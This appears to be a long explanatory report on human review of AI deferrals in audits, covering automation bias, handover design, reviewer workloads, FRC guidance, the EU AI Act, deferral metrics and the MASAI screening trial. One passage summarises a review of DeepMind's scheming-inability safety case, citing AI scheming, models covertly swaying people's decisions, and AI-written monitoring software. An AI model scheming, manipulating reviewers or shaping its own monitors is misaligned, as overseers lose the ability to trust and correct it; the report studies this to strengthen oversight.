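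Whether to show the reviewer the AI's view depends on why the AI handed the judgment back. If the AI was unsure, its leaning may be little better than chance, as it was for the Serengeti photographs, and leaving it out loses almost nothing. If the judgment is reserved for humans, the AI may be very accurate but lack the authority to decide. An assessor who is about to grant a certificate should certainly learn that the AI has found a cracked battery casing. Showing the finding after the assessor's first verdict provides that information without letting it replace the assessor's own examination.

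Reviewers take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. If a reviewer needs four minutes to decide on a payment unaided and one minute to confirm the AI's answer, 100 payments take nearly seven hours instead of less than two. A team that lacks the time to do this for every case can still require it for the judgments with the most serious consequences, which is better than requiring it everywhere without giving reviewers the time.

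### What the reviewer learns about the deferral

Most calculations of how much deferral improves accuracy assume that people decide deferred cases exactly as they would without any AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online, who each rated 80 photographs for how likely they were to contain an animal. The researchers chose photographs on which the AI had deferred, and made sure that its prediction was right for exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

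People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, although they did not measure effort. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy on average. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

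The note, one sentence on a screen, added between three and four correct answers per 100. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects differed slightly for them.

A newer experiment with professionals shows that the same kind of message can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, some combination of these, or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was likely to be wrong about at least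 one condition. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones.

| For the conditions with doubtful predictions | Decisions that were right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

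Withholding the doubtful predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their normal level. But clinicians still failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, about as many as when the AI was misleading them. Many seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though the software had made them confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the conditions whose predictions were withheld.

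In the experiment, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between working alone and receiving deferrals was not. The patients were also descriptions in an online survey, and people may take more care with real patients.

The results probably differ from Bondi's because the clinicians had to answer several questions about each patient, and the AI deferred on only some of them. Most audits resemble the clinicians' task. If an AI settles six of the eight judgments about a technical file and leaves two blank, an assessor may take the blanks to mean that it found nothing wrong. The handover should mark each blank as not yet examined by anyone, and the software should not accept the file until the assessor has entered a verdict on each one and the evidence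 for it. Jabbour's results make this precaution sensible, but the confirmation box was sensible too, so a team should test its wording on its own reviewers.

### What the handover contains

A reviewer who receives a case marked only "uncertain" must first work out what the AI was uncertain about. A useful handover for payment 418 might read as follows.

> **Question:** Did a second manager approve this payment of £14,200?
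> **Evidence that one did:** The form has a signature in the second box, dated 3 March.
> **Evidence that none did:** The only manager with authority over this account was on leave that day.
> **Reason for handing back:** The signature is illegible, so the form does not show who signed it.
> **Not examined:** The building's access log.

The question directs the reviewer to the doubtful signature, so that they don't simply approve the payment as a whole. Evidence on both sides gives the reviewer something to weigh, whereas a summary that supports one answer is effectively a recommendation. The last line shows where to look next. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* draws on research holding that good explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened and not another. A reviewer may therefore learn more from a comparison with payment 417, which the AI passed because its signature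 matched a sample on file, than from a long description of payment 418.

But the AI selects this evidence, and its selection can mislead even if every line is true. The investigators of the Hugging Face hack, for example, had to rely on their agents' accounts of transcripts they had not read closely themselves. A handover should link to the original documents, and the reviewer should open at least one before deciding.

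Stating the reason for a deferral also helps to get it to the right person. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, built this into an assistant that answers online merchants' questions about their shops. A coordinating AI passes each question to a smaller, specialised model. Those models often answered questions that they should have returned, so the researchers trained them to abstain, choose one of four reasons and add a short explanation. The four reasons carry over to an audit quite naturally:

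| Reason in *EARS* | What the explanation states | Example in an audit | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | What is unclear | Does a software agent with a manager's login count as a second manager? | Someone with authority to interpret the rule |
| Insufficient input | What is missing | The recording of a log stops halfway | Someone who can obtain the rest |
| Missing capability | What the model cannot do | A contract is in a language the AI reads badly | A specialist in that language |
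| Misrouting | Who should handle it | Should the company notify its regulator? | Whoever is responsible for such notices |

Several AI judges labelled real conversations to create the training examples, and Xie and colleagues kept an abstention label only if all the judges agreed on the reason. The training set contained 13,853 examples, 1,086 of them abstentions. In a test, the share of 4,000 questions that the specialised models handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. An AI did most of the marking, and it agreed with human experts 88.3% of the time when the researchers checked it.

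This is good evidence that a fairly small model can learn to report why it is abstaining. It is weaker evidence that such reports help people, because in this system they go to another AI. A coordinating model can read every explanation with the same attention, whereas a human reviewer may stop reading them after the fiftieth. An audit team would also need to add a fifth category to the four, for abstaining when the AI has an answer but somebody else has to decide.

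### Who receives the case, and how many

Experience with AI support seems to protect people from some of these effects. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who had never used AI support in practice missed 13 percentage points more of the needed treatments when the AI deferred than when they worked alone. Among those who had used it, the increase was 2 points. The comparison is exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more fully trained doctors, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

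The effect of length of training was less clear. Wrong AI predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 points and of doctors by 10. When the AI withheld those predictions, the first group recovered 13 points and the doctors only 2. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that its most senior people will handle deferred cases best. It can give the same sample of cases to several kinds of reviewer and compare their accuracy, which also gives it the human error rate it needs to set the threshold.

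Two reviewers are better than one only if they work separately. If each misses 30% of rare faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals. Two people who read the same slanted summary, or who each assume the other has checked, will often miss the same fault. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's.

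Even the best reviewer can't review cases properly if there are too many. Someone who has six hours a day for deferred cases and needs ten minutes for each can decide 36 a day. If the AI hands back 100 a day, the reviewer has to either leave 64 waiting or spend less than four minutes on each.

Bondi and colleagues capped the share of photographs that the AI could defer to people, settling on 1%. Within that cap, they searched for the range of scores in which deferring would make the combined system most accurate. By their estimate, this reduced the monthly workload from about 109,000 photographs to 1,000, and from 302 hours to 3. The drawback is that the AI decides everything above the cap, including cases that a person would have decided better, and such a cap isn't possible for reserved judgments.

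It is usually safer for an audit to limit how many cases each reviewer takes, but not how many the AI may hand back. When the AI hands back more cases than the reviewers can handle, the excess shows up as a backlog, and a manager has to hire more people, extend the deadline or reduce the scope of the audit. Without a limit per reviewer, the reviewers absorb the excess by reading less, and the manager may never find out.

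### Power to disagree and to stop

A reviewer with enough time and evidence can still be a rubber stamp if disagreeing brings extra work or blame, or changes nothing. The simplest remedy is to require a one-line reason and a pointer to the evidence for every verdict, so that approving a doubtful payment takes as long as questioning it. The firm should also decide in advance not to blame reviewers for delays caused by honest false alarms.

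A reviewer's disagreement must also have an effect. If a partner can release an audit report while a reviewer's objection is still open, the reviewer is only an adviser. The firm may have good reasons to let a partner overrule a reviewer, but the partner should then record the decision and the reason under the partner's own name.

Reviewers sometimes need to do more than overturn one decision. Suppose a reviewer finds that three payments from the same branch have signatures copied from one original. If the reviewer only rejects those three, the AI could still approve the next forgery from that branch. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone uses the results of many cases to change the AI or how people use it. This reviewer needs the authority to suspend the AI's approvals for the whole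 branch and a way to directly contact whoever can fix the cause. Many reviewers will hesitate to stop a large audit on a suspicion, but the decision is easier if the suspension ends after a day unless a second person confirms it.

### What the FRC asks of reviewers

The FRC's guidance of March 2026 covers several of these choices. It recommends that reviewers be able to spot faults in the AI's output, which may mean bringing in a specialist. They should check that the output is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its purpose, and that it fits what they know about the company. They should also know the tool's typical faults, such as output that sounds confident when it is wrong.

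The guidance adds that a review may involve forming an independent view and comparing the AI's output with it. For instance, if the AI has listed the risks of serious errors in the accounts, the auditor might draw up their own list. The FRC does not say that the auditor should do this before reading the AI's list, although much of the benefit probably depends on doing it first.

For AI agents, firms should choose control points where a person reviews interim results or authorises the next action. The FRC leaves the number and position of these points to the firm's professional judgment. It also accepts lighter review of tools that have performed well in tests. This is sensible as long as reviewers check fewer cases and examine each one properly. Glancing more quickly at every case creates the conditions in which people miss rare faults.

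Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, welcomed the guidance but complained in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that automation bias is "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance mentions the bias in four places, but all four are brief, so his main point holds. In one, the FRC advises firms to teach staff strategies for avoiding the bias but describes none. In another, it names the bias as a possible cause of bad decisions at control points, and in the other two it calls on reviewers to be aware of the bias or to understand it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent automation bias, awareness is a weak defence, and firms need to change the order of work, the caseload and the content of the handover.

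### Article 14 and the difficulty of testing compliance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An AI that checks a company's ledger would normally not be high-risk, but one that evaluates employees' performance could be. Auditors will also use Article 14 as a criterion when they assess other companies' high-risk products.

The article requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

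Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias. But the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets in a day and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system, and on-screen warnings can't make up for bad choices about either.

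It is also hard to establish whether anyone has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In the first, an assessor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer has been trained, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. This is inexpensive, but Cigna's doctors could have passed a similar checklist while signing a refusal every 1.2 seconds. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and correct its errors.

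An experiment tests what the law aims to achieve, but it needs specialists in human behaviour and costs far more, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it when the AI or the staff change. For some aims, such as fairness, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its oversight was the best available.

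They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That is the wrong trigger for catching rubber-stamping, since a decayed review process can still produce a clear checklist result. An assessor would do better to divide the reviewers' hours by the number of cases they decided. If reviewers spent only a few seconds per case, or if a wrong approval could injure someone, the assessor should ask for a test with real reviewers, however good the paperwork looks. The test can use seeded cases, and the firm's records of how often reviewers override the AI give a first hint of where to look.

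### When a safety case relies on human oversight

Developers of the most capable AI systems also cite human oversight as a reason to consider those systems safe. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. One premise was that companies' normal oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled from causing such harm. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause it, and tests suggested that Gemini was not.

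Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining the argument and rejected that premise as unproven, on five grounds:

- The safety case does not specify the oversight. It leaves out who reviews, who may approve, how fast they can intervene, how they escalate a problem and how they shut the system down.
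- Ordinary oversight of people has failed to prevent severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that cost it more than $460 million within 45 minutes, and no stealth was involved.
- AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.
- In practice, oversight of AI is likely to be weaker than oversight of staff, because checking costs money and people check less as their trust grows.
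- Reviewers are prone to automation bias, fatigue from too many alerts, time pressure and manipulation by the AI's own output.

As evidence for the last reason, Barrett and colleagues could cite DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. They add that the oversight may weaken over time. If AI systems help write the software that later monitors AI systems, that software is no longer independent of the systems it checks.

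The reviewers acknowledge that their objection is limited. They claim only that the published argument does not establish that oversight at DeepMind works or that severe harm will not follow. DeepMind had itself listed several of these weaknesses, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company used the document to decide on a release or wrote it as research.

Their first reason is the most useful to an auditor, because it applies to any product whose maker relies on human review. When the maker states in a technical file that a person reviews the system's outputs, the auditor can ask who that person is, what they see before they decide, how many cases they handle an hour, what they are allowed to stop, and when they last stopped something.

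## Measuring whether the right judgments are handed back

Suppose a firm's AI auditor faces 10,000 judgments in a year and would get 300 of them wrong if it decided them all. It hands back 1,000 to people, including 150 of the 300 it would get wrong. Four figures describe how well it chose which judgments to hand back.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of handed-back judgments that the AI would have got wrong | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
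| Recall: the share of the AI's errors that it handed back | 150 / 300 | 50% |
| Gain over random deferral | 150 / 30 | 5 times |
| Selective risk: the error rate among the verdicts the AI kept | 150 / 9,000 | 1.7% |

The 30 in the third row is the number of errors that 1,000 random judgments would contain, since the AI errs on 3% of all cases. A precision of 15% means that people review 850 verdicts that were right, but it is half the highest precision possible, because the AI made only 300 errors and hands back 1,000 cases.

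Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the AI handed back only the 100 judgments it was least sure of and 50 of them were wrong, precision would rise to 50% and recall would fall to 17%. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for both figures. The firm should exclude reserved judgments from both, since a person decides those whether or not the AI would have erred.

### Separating the choice of cases from the review

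The firm's reviewers correct 110 of the 150 errors they receive and wrongly overturn 20 of the 850 sound verdicts. That leaves 210 errors: 150 in verdicts the AI kept, 40 the reviewers missed and 20 they introduced. Other arrangements would have left the following numbers of errors, assuming that under each one these reviewers correct 73% of the errors they receive and wrongly overturn 2.4% of the sound verdicts.

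| Arrangement | Errors left |
|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 300 |
| The AI hands back 1,000 cases to these reviewers | 210 |
| These reviewers receive 1,000 cases picked at random | 301 |
| These reviewers receive all 10,000 cases | 308 |
| The AI hands back 1,000 cases, and the reviewers approve every verdict | 300 |
| The AI hands back 1,000 cases to reviewers who are never wrong | 150 |

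Random deferral gains nothing because the reviewers would correct about 22 of the 30 errors they received but wrongly change about 23 of the 970 correct verdicts. These reviewers are useful only if errors are common in the cases they receive.

If the reviewers start rubber-stamping cases, precision, recall and selective risk don't change, but the firm is left with 300 errors. It would have roughly the same number if its reviewers worked as carefully as before but the AI chose cases at random. The firm would need to reduce caseloads or change the order of work to address the first problem, and improve the confidence signal to address the second. It can't tell which problem it has if it tracks only the final number of errors.

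### The errors that nobody sees

Measuring recall and selective risk requires knowing about the 150 errors among the 9,000 verdicts the AI issued itself. In practice nobody reviews those verdicts, so the errors stay hidden unless a scandal or a later audit exposes them.

The data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions that people hope to improve, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

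A second AI could also hand back 1,000 cases containing 150 errors, but keep 1,350 errors instead of 150. Its precision would also be 15%, and its reviewers would have the same experience. But its selective risk would be 15% too, so it would be choosing cases no better than random selection. The firm couldn't tell the two AIs apart by studying the cases they handed back, however carefully.

The remedy is for people to re-judge a random sample of the cases the AI decided itself. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar check for researchers who use AI to label records, for example by whether a job posting offers remote work. People commonly check only the records the AI flagged, so they never find the ones it missed. The paper also says the checker must not see the outcome under study, such as salary, because someone who sees a high salary may be inclined to label the job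 remote.

For an audit, this means giving the checker the original evidence without the AI's verdict or confidence. Mixing the re-checks with ordinary handed-back cases also helps, so the checker can't tell them apart.

Suppose the firm re-checks 600 of the 9,000 verdicts and finds 10 errors. The best estimate of the selective risk is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 3%. The AI may therefore have kept between about 70 and 270 errors, and its recall may be between 35% and 68%. If the firm has promised a selective risk of at most 2%, it can't conclude from this sample that it has met that limit. With 40 errors in 2,400 re-checks, the interval would narrow to about 1.2% to 2.3%, but the firm would then be re-checking more than twice as many cases as the AI handed back.

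Checkers make mistakes too, and these can greatly distort the measured error rate when real errors are rare. If the checkers were as fallible as the firm's reviewers, they would find about 7 of the 10 real errors and wrongly dispute about 14 of the 590 sound verdicts. The firm would then report 21 errors, or 3.5%, about twice the true rate. A second expert should therefore settle every disagreement between the checker and the AI before it counts as an error. This removes most of the false errors but does not recover the three real ones that the checkers missed.

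Measuring precision takes the same care. The reviewers overturned 130 verdicts, so the precision calculated from the firm's records is 13%. The true figure is 15%, which the firm can estimate only by having someone else re-decide a sample of the handed-back cases.

The firm can sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as it picks at random within each group. For example, it could re-check 300 verdicts on its 1,000 largest contracts and 300 of the other 8,000. Each error found among the large contracts would then represent about 3 errors in that group, and each error found among the rest would represent about 27. But the firm must not exempt any group, such as the verdicts with the highest confidence, because verdicts based on forged evidence may well be among them.

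### Re-checking while the audit runs

A firm can use the same random checks to adjust its confidence threshold from day to day. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that aim to limit the share of the AI's errors that no person examines. Without spot checks, that share is 100% minus recall. In the simplest method, people review every verdict whose confidence is below the threshold and spot-check a small random share of the others. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when a reviewer finds an error in a verdict below the threshold.

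Suppose the firm wants no more than 10% of errors to escape and spot-checks 5% of the confident verdicts. The method's formula then raises the required level 170 times as much for an error found in a spot check as it lowers it for an error found below that level. The ratio is this large because each error found in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors, 19 of which escaped.

The method works even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated or the cases change over time, because the proof assumes nothing about either. A poor confidence signal just leads to more reviews. But the guarantee holds only on average, and it is loose until many errors have occurred, so it is of little use for an AI that rarely errs. For such an AI, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all judgments.

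They also assume that the reviewer is always right. The reviewers in our example missed 40 of the 150 errors they were given, and the firm would need to add those to the errors that escaped.

Checks become less informative as they age. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies systems that approve or block financial transactions, where it often takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right. Deng proves that past checks alone can't guarantee today's error rate, because the same history is compatible with today's automatic decisions being all correct or all wrong. Someone therefore also has to state in advance how fast the error rate could plausibly rise.

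If the firm accepts a selective risk of 2% and allows for it to rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, a sample that is five months old on average must show that the risk was below 1.5%. The allowance is an assumption that the firm can't confirm by watching for changes in the AI's confidence scores.

Re-checks also compete with reviews for the same people. On one set of transactions, Deng's system automated 84.4% of decisions, yet people still had to examine 24.1%, because the checks came on top of the 15.6% that the system left to them. With too few checks, a firm has to wait longer for the evidence it needs to automate a decision. With too many, the checks use up the time that automation was supposed to save. (Deng simulated the checks and, for these figures, assumed that the risk did not change over time.)

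### Scores that summarise the whole curve

Precision and recall depend on the threshold. A firm comparing suppliers may not have chosen a threshold yet, so researchers have devised scores that cover every threshold at once.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is still a popular measure, according to *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

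The corrected measure, AUGRC, is based on the errors the AI keeps divided by all judgments, instead of only those it decides. In our example, that gives 150 / 10,000, or 1.5%, compared with a selective risk of 1.7%. AUGRC averages this figure over all levels of coverage.

The difference is easiest to see on a very small scale. Suppose an AI gives ten verdicts, one of them wrong, and ranks them by confidence:

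| Place of the wrong verdict | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 10th (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first to second place improves AURC nine times as much as moving it from ninth to tenth. AUGRC improves by the same amount each time. For verdicts that are simply right or wrong, it follows from the accuracy *a* and the ranking score AUROC:

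AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½ × (1 − *a*)².

An AI with 97% accuracy would score 0.015 with random confidence and 0.00045 with a perfect ranking.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods of measuring confidence on six collections of images. Switching the evaluation metric from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. In one comparison, AURC gave a better score to a method that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its answers by confidence. The confident errors behind this result tended to involve ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Audit firms face the same danger because their answer keys come from experts, who also make mistakes.

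If a supplier offers two confidence scores for the same verdicts, AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC (*One Score, Two Decisions*, 2026), so it adds no independent evidence. And if AUGRC counts only right and wrong verdicts, it gives a missed forgery the same weight as a misfiled taxi receipt. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every level of coverage and still differ in how much harm their errors cause.

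Once a firm knows its risk limit, the amount of human review needed to meet it is a more useful measure than either area. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second system needed almost a quarter fewer reviews, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown.

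### What handing back changed

Researchers usually judge a deferral system by its overall accuracy. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better the handed-back cases turned out than they would have if the AI had decided them.

The gain in accuracy from handing cases back is easy to calculate if the AI records a verdict on each case first and somebody establishes the right answers. In our example, the AI was right on 850 of the 1,000 cases it handed back, or 85%. After the review, 940 verdicts were right, or 94%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Accuracy over all 10,000 judgments rose by only 0.9 points, from 97% to 97.9%, because only a tenth of them were handed back. A manager who saw only the overall figures might conclude that the reviewers achieved very little.

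When the AI gives no verdict on a handed-back case, or the supplier won't disclose it, the firm can compare cases just on either side of the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If the AI hands back every judgment with more than a 5% chance of error, a case at 4.9% is nearly the same as one at 5.1%, except that the AI decides the first and a person decides the second. If 95% of verdicts just below the threshold turn out to be right, and 97% of those just above it, people improve accuracy by about 2 points at the threshold, and the firm should consider handing back more cases.

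The comparison gives no information about cases far from the threshold. It also fails if something else makes accuracy jump at the threshold. For example, an auditee may have learned where the threshold is and adjusted its documents to stay below it.

Palomba and colleagues tried both methods with seven deferral systems on one artificial and four real datasets. On hate-speech detection, people improved accuracy by 29.5 points when the system handed back about a tenth of the cases, but by only 1.9 points when it handed back everything. On photographs of galaxies, handing back 10% or 20% of cases brought no statistically significant improvement, and handing back more than 30% made the results worse. Comparisons at the threshold were mostly inconclusive on the real data, perhaps because the samples were small, so an audit firm with a few hundred cases can expect to learn little from them.

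The study also split its chest X-ray results by patients' sex. When the system handed back 20% of cases, people improved accuracy on those cases by 26.2 points for male patients. The improvement for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. Women may still have benefited, but a single average would have hidden the difference. An audit firm can split its own results by language, client size or type of document.

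### Testing the reviewers

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting stored pictures of guns and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that the fake threats give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are so rare.

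An audit firm can do the same with seeded cases. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for scientific work that transfers well. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces exactly one error. In the payments case, they could take a payment with a confirmed approval and replace the signature. Some reviewers then receive the case with neutral instructions, and others receive it with a request to look for errors. If the second group finds far more of the errors, the reviewers have the skill but don't normally apply it.

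The firm should also seed sound cases that look suspicious, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It can place some seeds in the AI's own queue as well, to test whether the AI hands them back. It needs a reliable way to remove every seed before the audit report goes out.

A small number of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's catch rate. If a team catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, its true catch rate is probably between 59% and 87%. If one reviewer catches 7 of 10, the range is 35% to 93%, which is too wide to justify a bonus or a reprimand.

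Seeds can also mislead by making errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert. That is welcome if the seeding continues, but a one-week test will overstate normal performance. Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds by an odd date or a familiar template, and warn their colleagues. Managers who want good results may choose easy seeds. It helps if someone outside the review team builds the seeds from real errors that reviewers missed, and later asks reviewers which cases they thought were tests.

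The override rate, the share of AI verdicts that reviewers overturn, is easy to collect. In our example it is 13%. If it drops to zero while the AI's error rate on these cases stays at 15%, reviewers are approving verdicts without properly checking them. But a plausible rate is only weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. Reviewers who overturned 130 verdicts at random would correct about 20 errors and create about 110, leaving the firm with roughly 390 errors instead of 210. If a manager sets a target of 13%, reviewers may meet it by overturning verdicts that make little difference.

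Time per case reveals reviews that are too fast to be real, like the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal. For longer reviews, it is a weak signal. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people checking AI agents' work find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A slow review may be no better, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Records of which documents a reviewer opened are slightly harder to fake.

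A firm that rewards speed will undermine all these measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the AI not harm employees' careers where managers measure throughput, and that training include cases in which the AI is known to be wrong.

### Judgments without a known right answer

Measuring precision and recall requires someone to establish which verdicts were wrong. For some judgments nobody can do this, so a firm may instead compare how much the AI disagrees with people to how much people disagree with each other.

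Governments often have two people score each tender (a supplier's bid for a contract) and then reconcile their differences. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people. Tenders have no definitive correct score, so the researchers compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Two people were inconsistent in 3.0% of assessments, and a person and the AI in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the AI could safely take over part of the work.

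This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. On 200 cases, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case. To rule out that the AI adds one percentage point of inconsistency, the researchers would have needed roughly 3,600 independent comparisons of each kind (for an 80% chance of success at 95% confidence). They also applied their 5% limit to the AI's inconsistency rate instead of to the increase over the human rate. An AI that was inconsistent in 4.9% of cases would have passed, although that rate is over 60% higher than the rate between two people.

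If human assessors tend to favour large, familiar suppliers, an AI with the same bias will agree with them more often than a fair one would. The overall agreement rate can also hide a pattern, such as an AI that disagrees with the assessors only on bids from new companies.

To help decide what to hand back, the firm can have two people and the AI independently judge a sample of the cases the AI would keep. If the AI disagrees with each person much more often than the two people disagree with each other, it is probably keeping too many cases. If the two people often disagree, a person may need to choose the method and record the reasons.

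Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. When a notified body refuses a certificate, nobody discovers whether the device would have hurt anyone. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in patients whose chance of recovery is unknown because of decisions about their treatment. It uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and experts' estimates where it is not. An audit firm that follows this approach should publish the two results separately, because an expert's estimate is much weaker evidence than an outcome.

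### A randomised trial of AI-directed review

The most convincing way to test an arrangement is to assign cases at random to it or to the old one and compare the results. The largest example so far is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the normal practice, or with the help of an AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images.

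The trial's final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. The figures for detection and workload come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that brings together the trial's three analyses.

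| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers matter most here because they include the errors that the arrangement failed to catch. Most missed tumours are eventually discovered, which partly solves the selective labels problem in this case.

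Some reports overstated this result, including AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), which reported a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count an increase of up to 20% as no worse, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed. The higher sensitivity is statistically significant. Sánchez notes that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

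For an audit firm, the trial is good evidence that an AI can direct human attention well, but it does not show that an AI can safely decide alone, because a radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sending some images to a second reader from the benefit of the AI's help with detection. Auditing also differs from detecting tumours, because missed audit faults may never come to light and a dishonest auditee might study the AI in order to escape it.

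*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of a mammography AI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Someone who measured recall only on the cancers radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, even though recall on the missed cancers was about half as high and did not improve.

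An audit firm could run a similar trial by randomly assigning files to AI-directed or ordinary review. Experts would then re-decide a sample from each group without knowing which group a file came from. Their review would replace the two years of follow-up used in Sweden, because audit errors don't surface by themselves.

### What an audit body should publish

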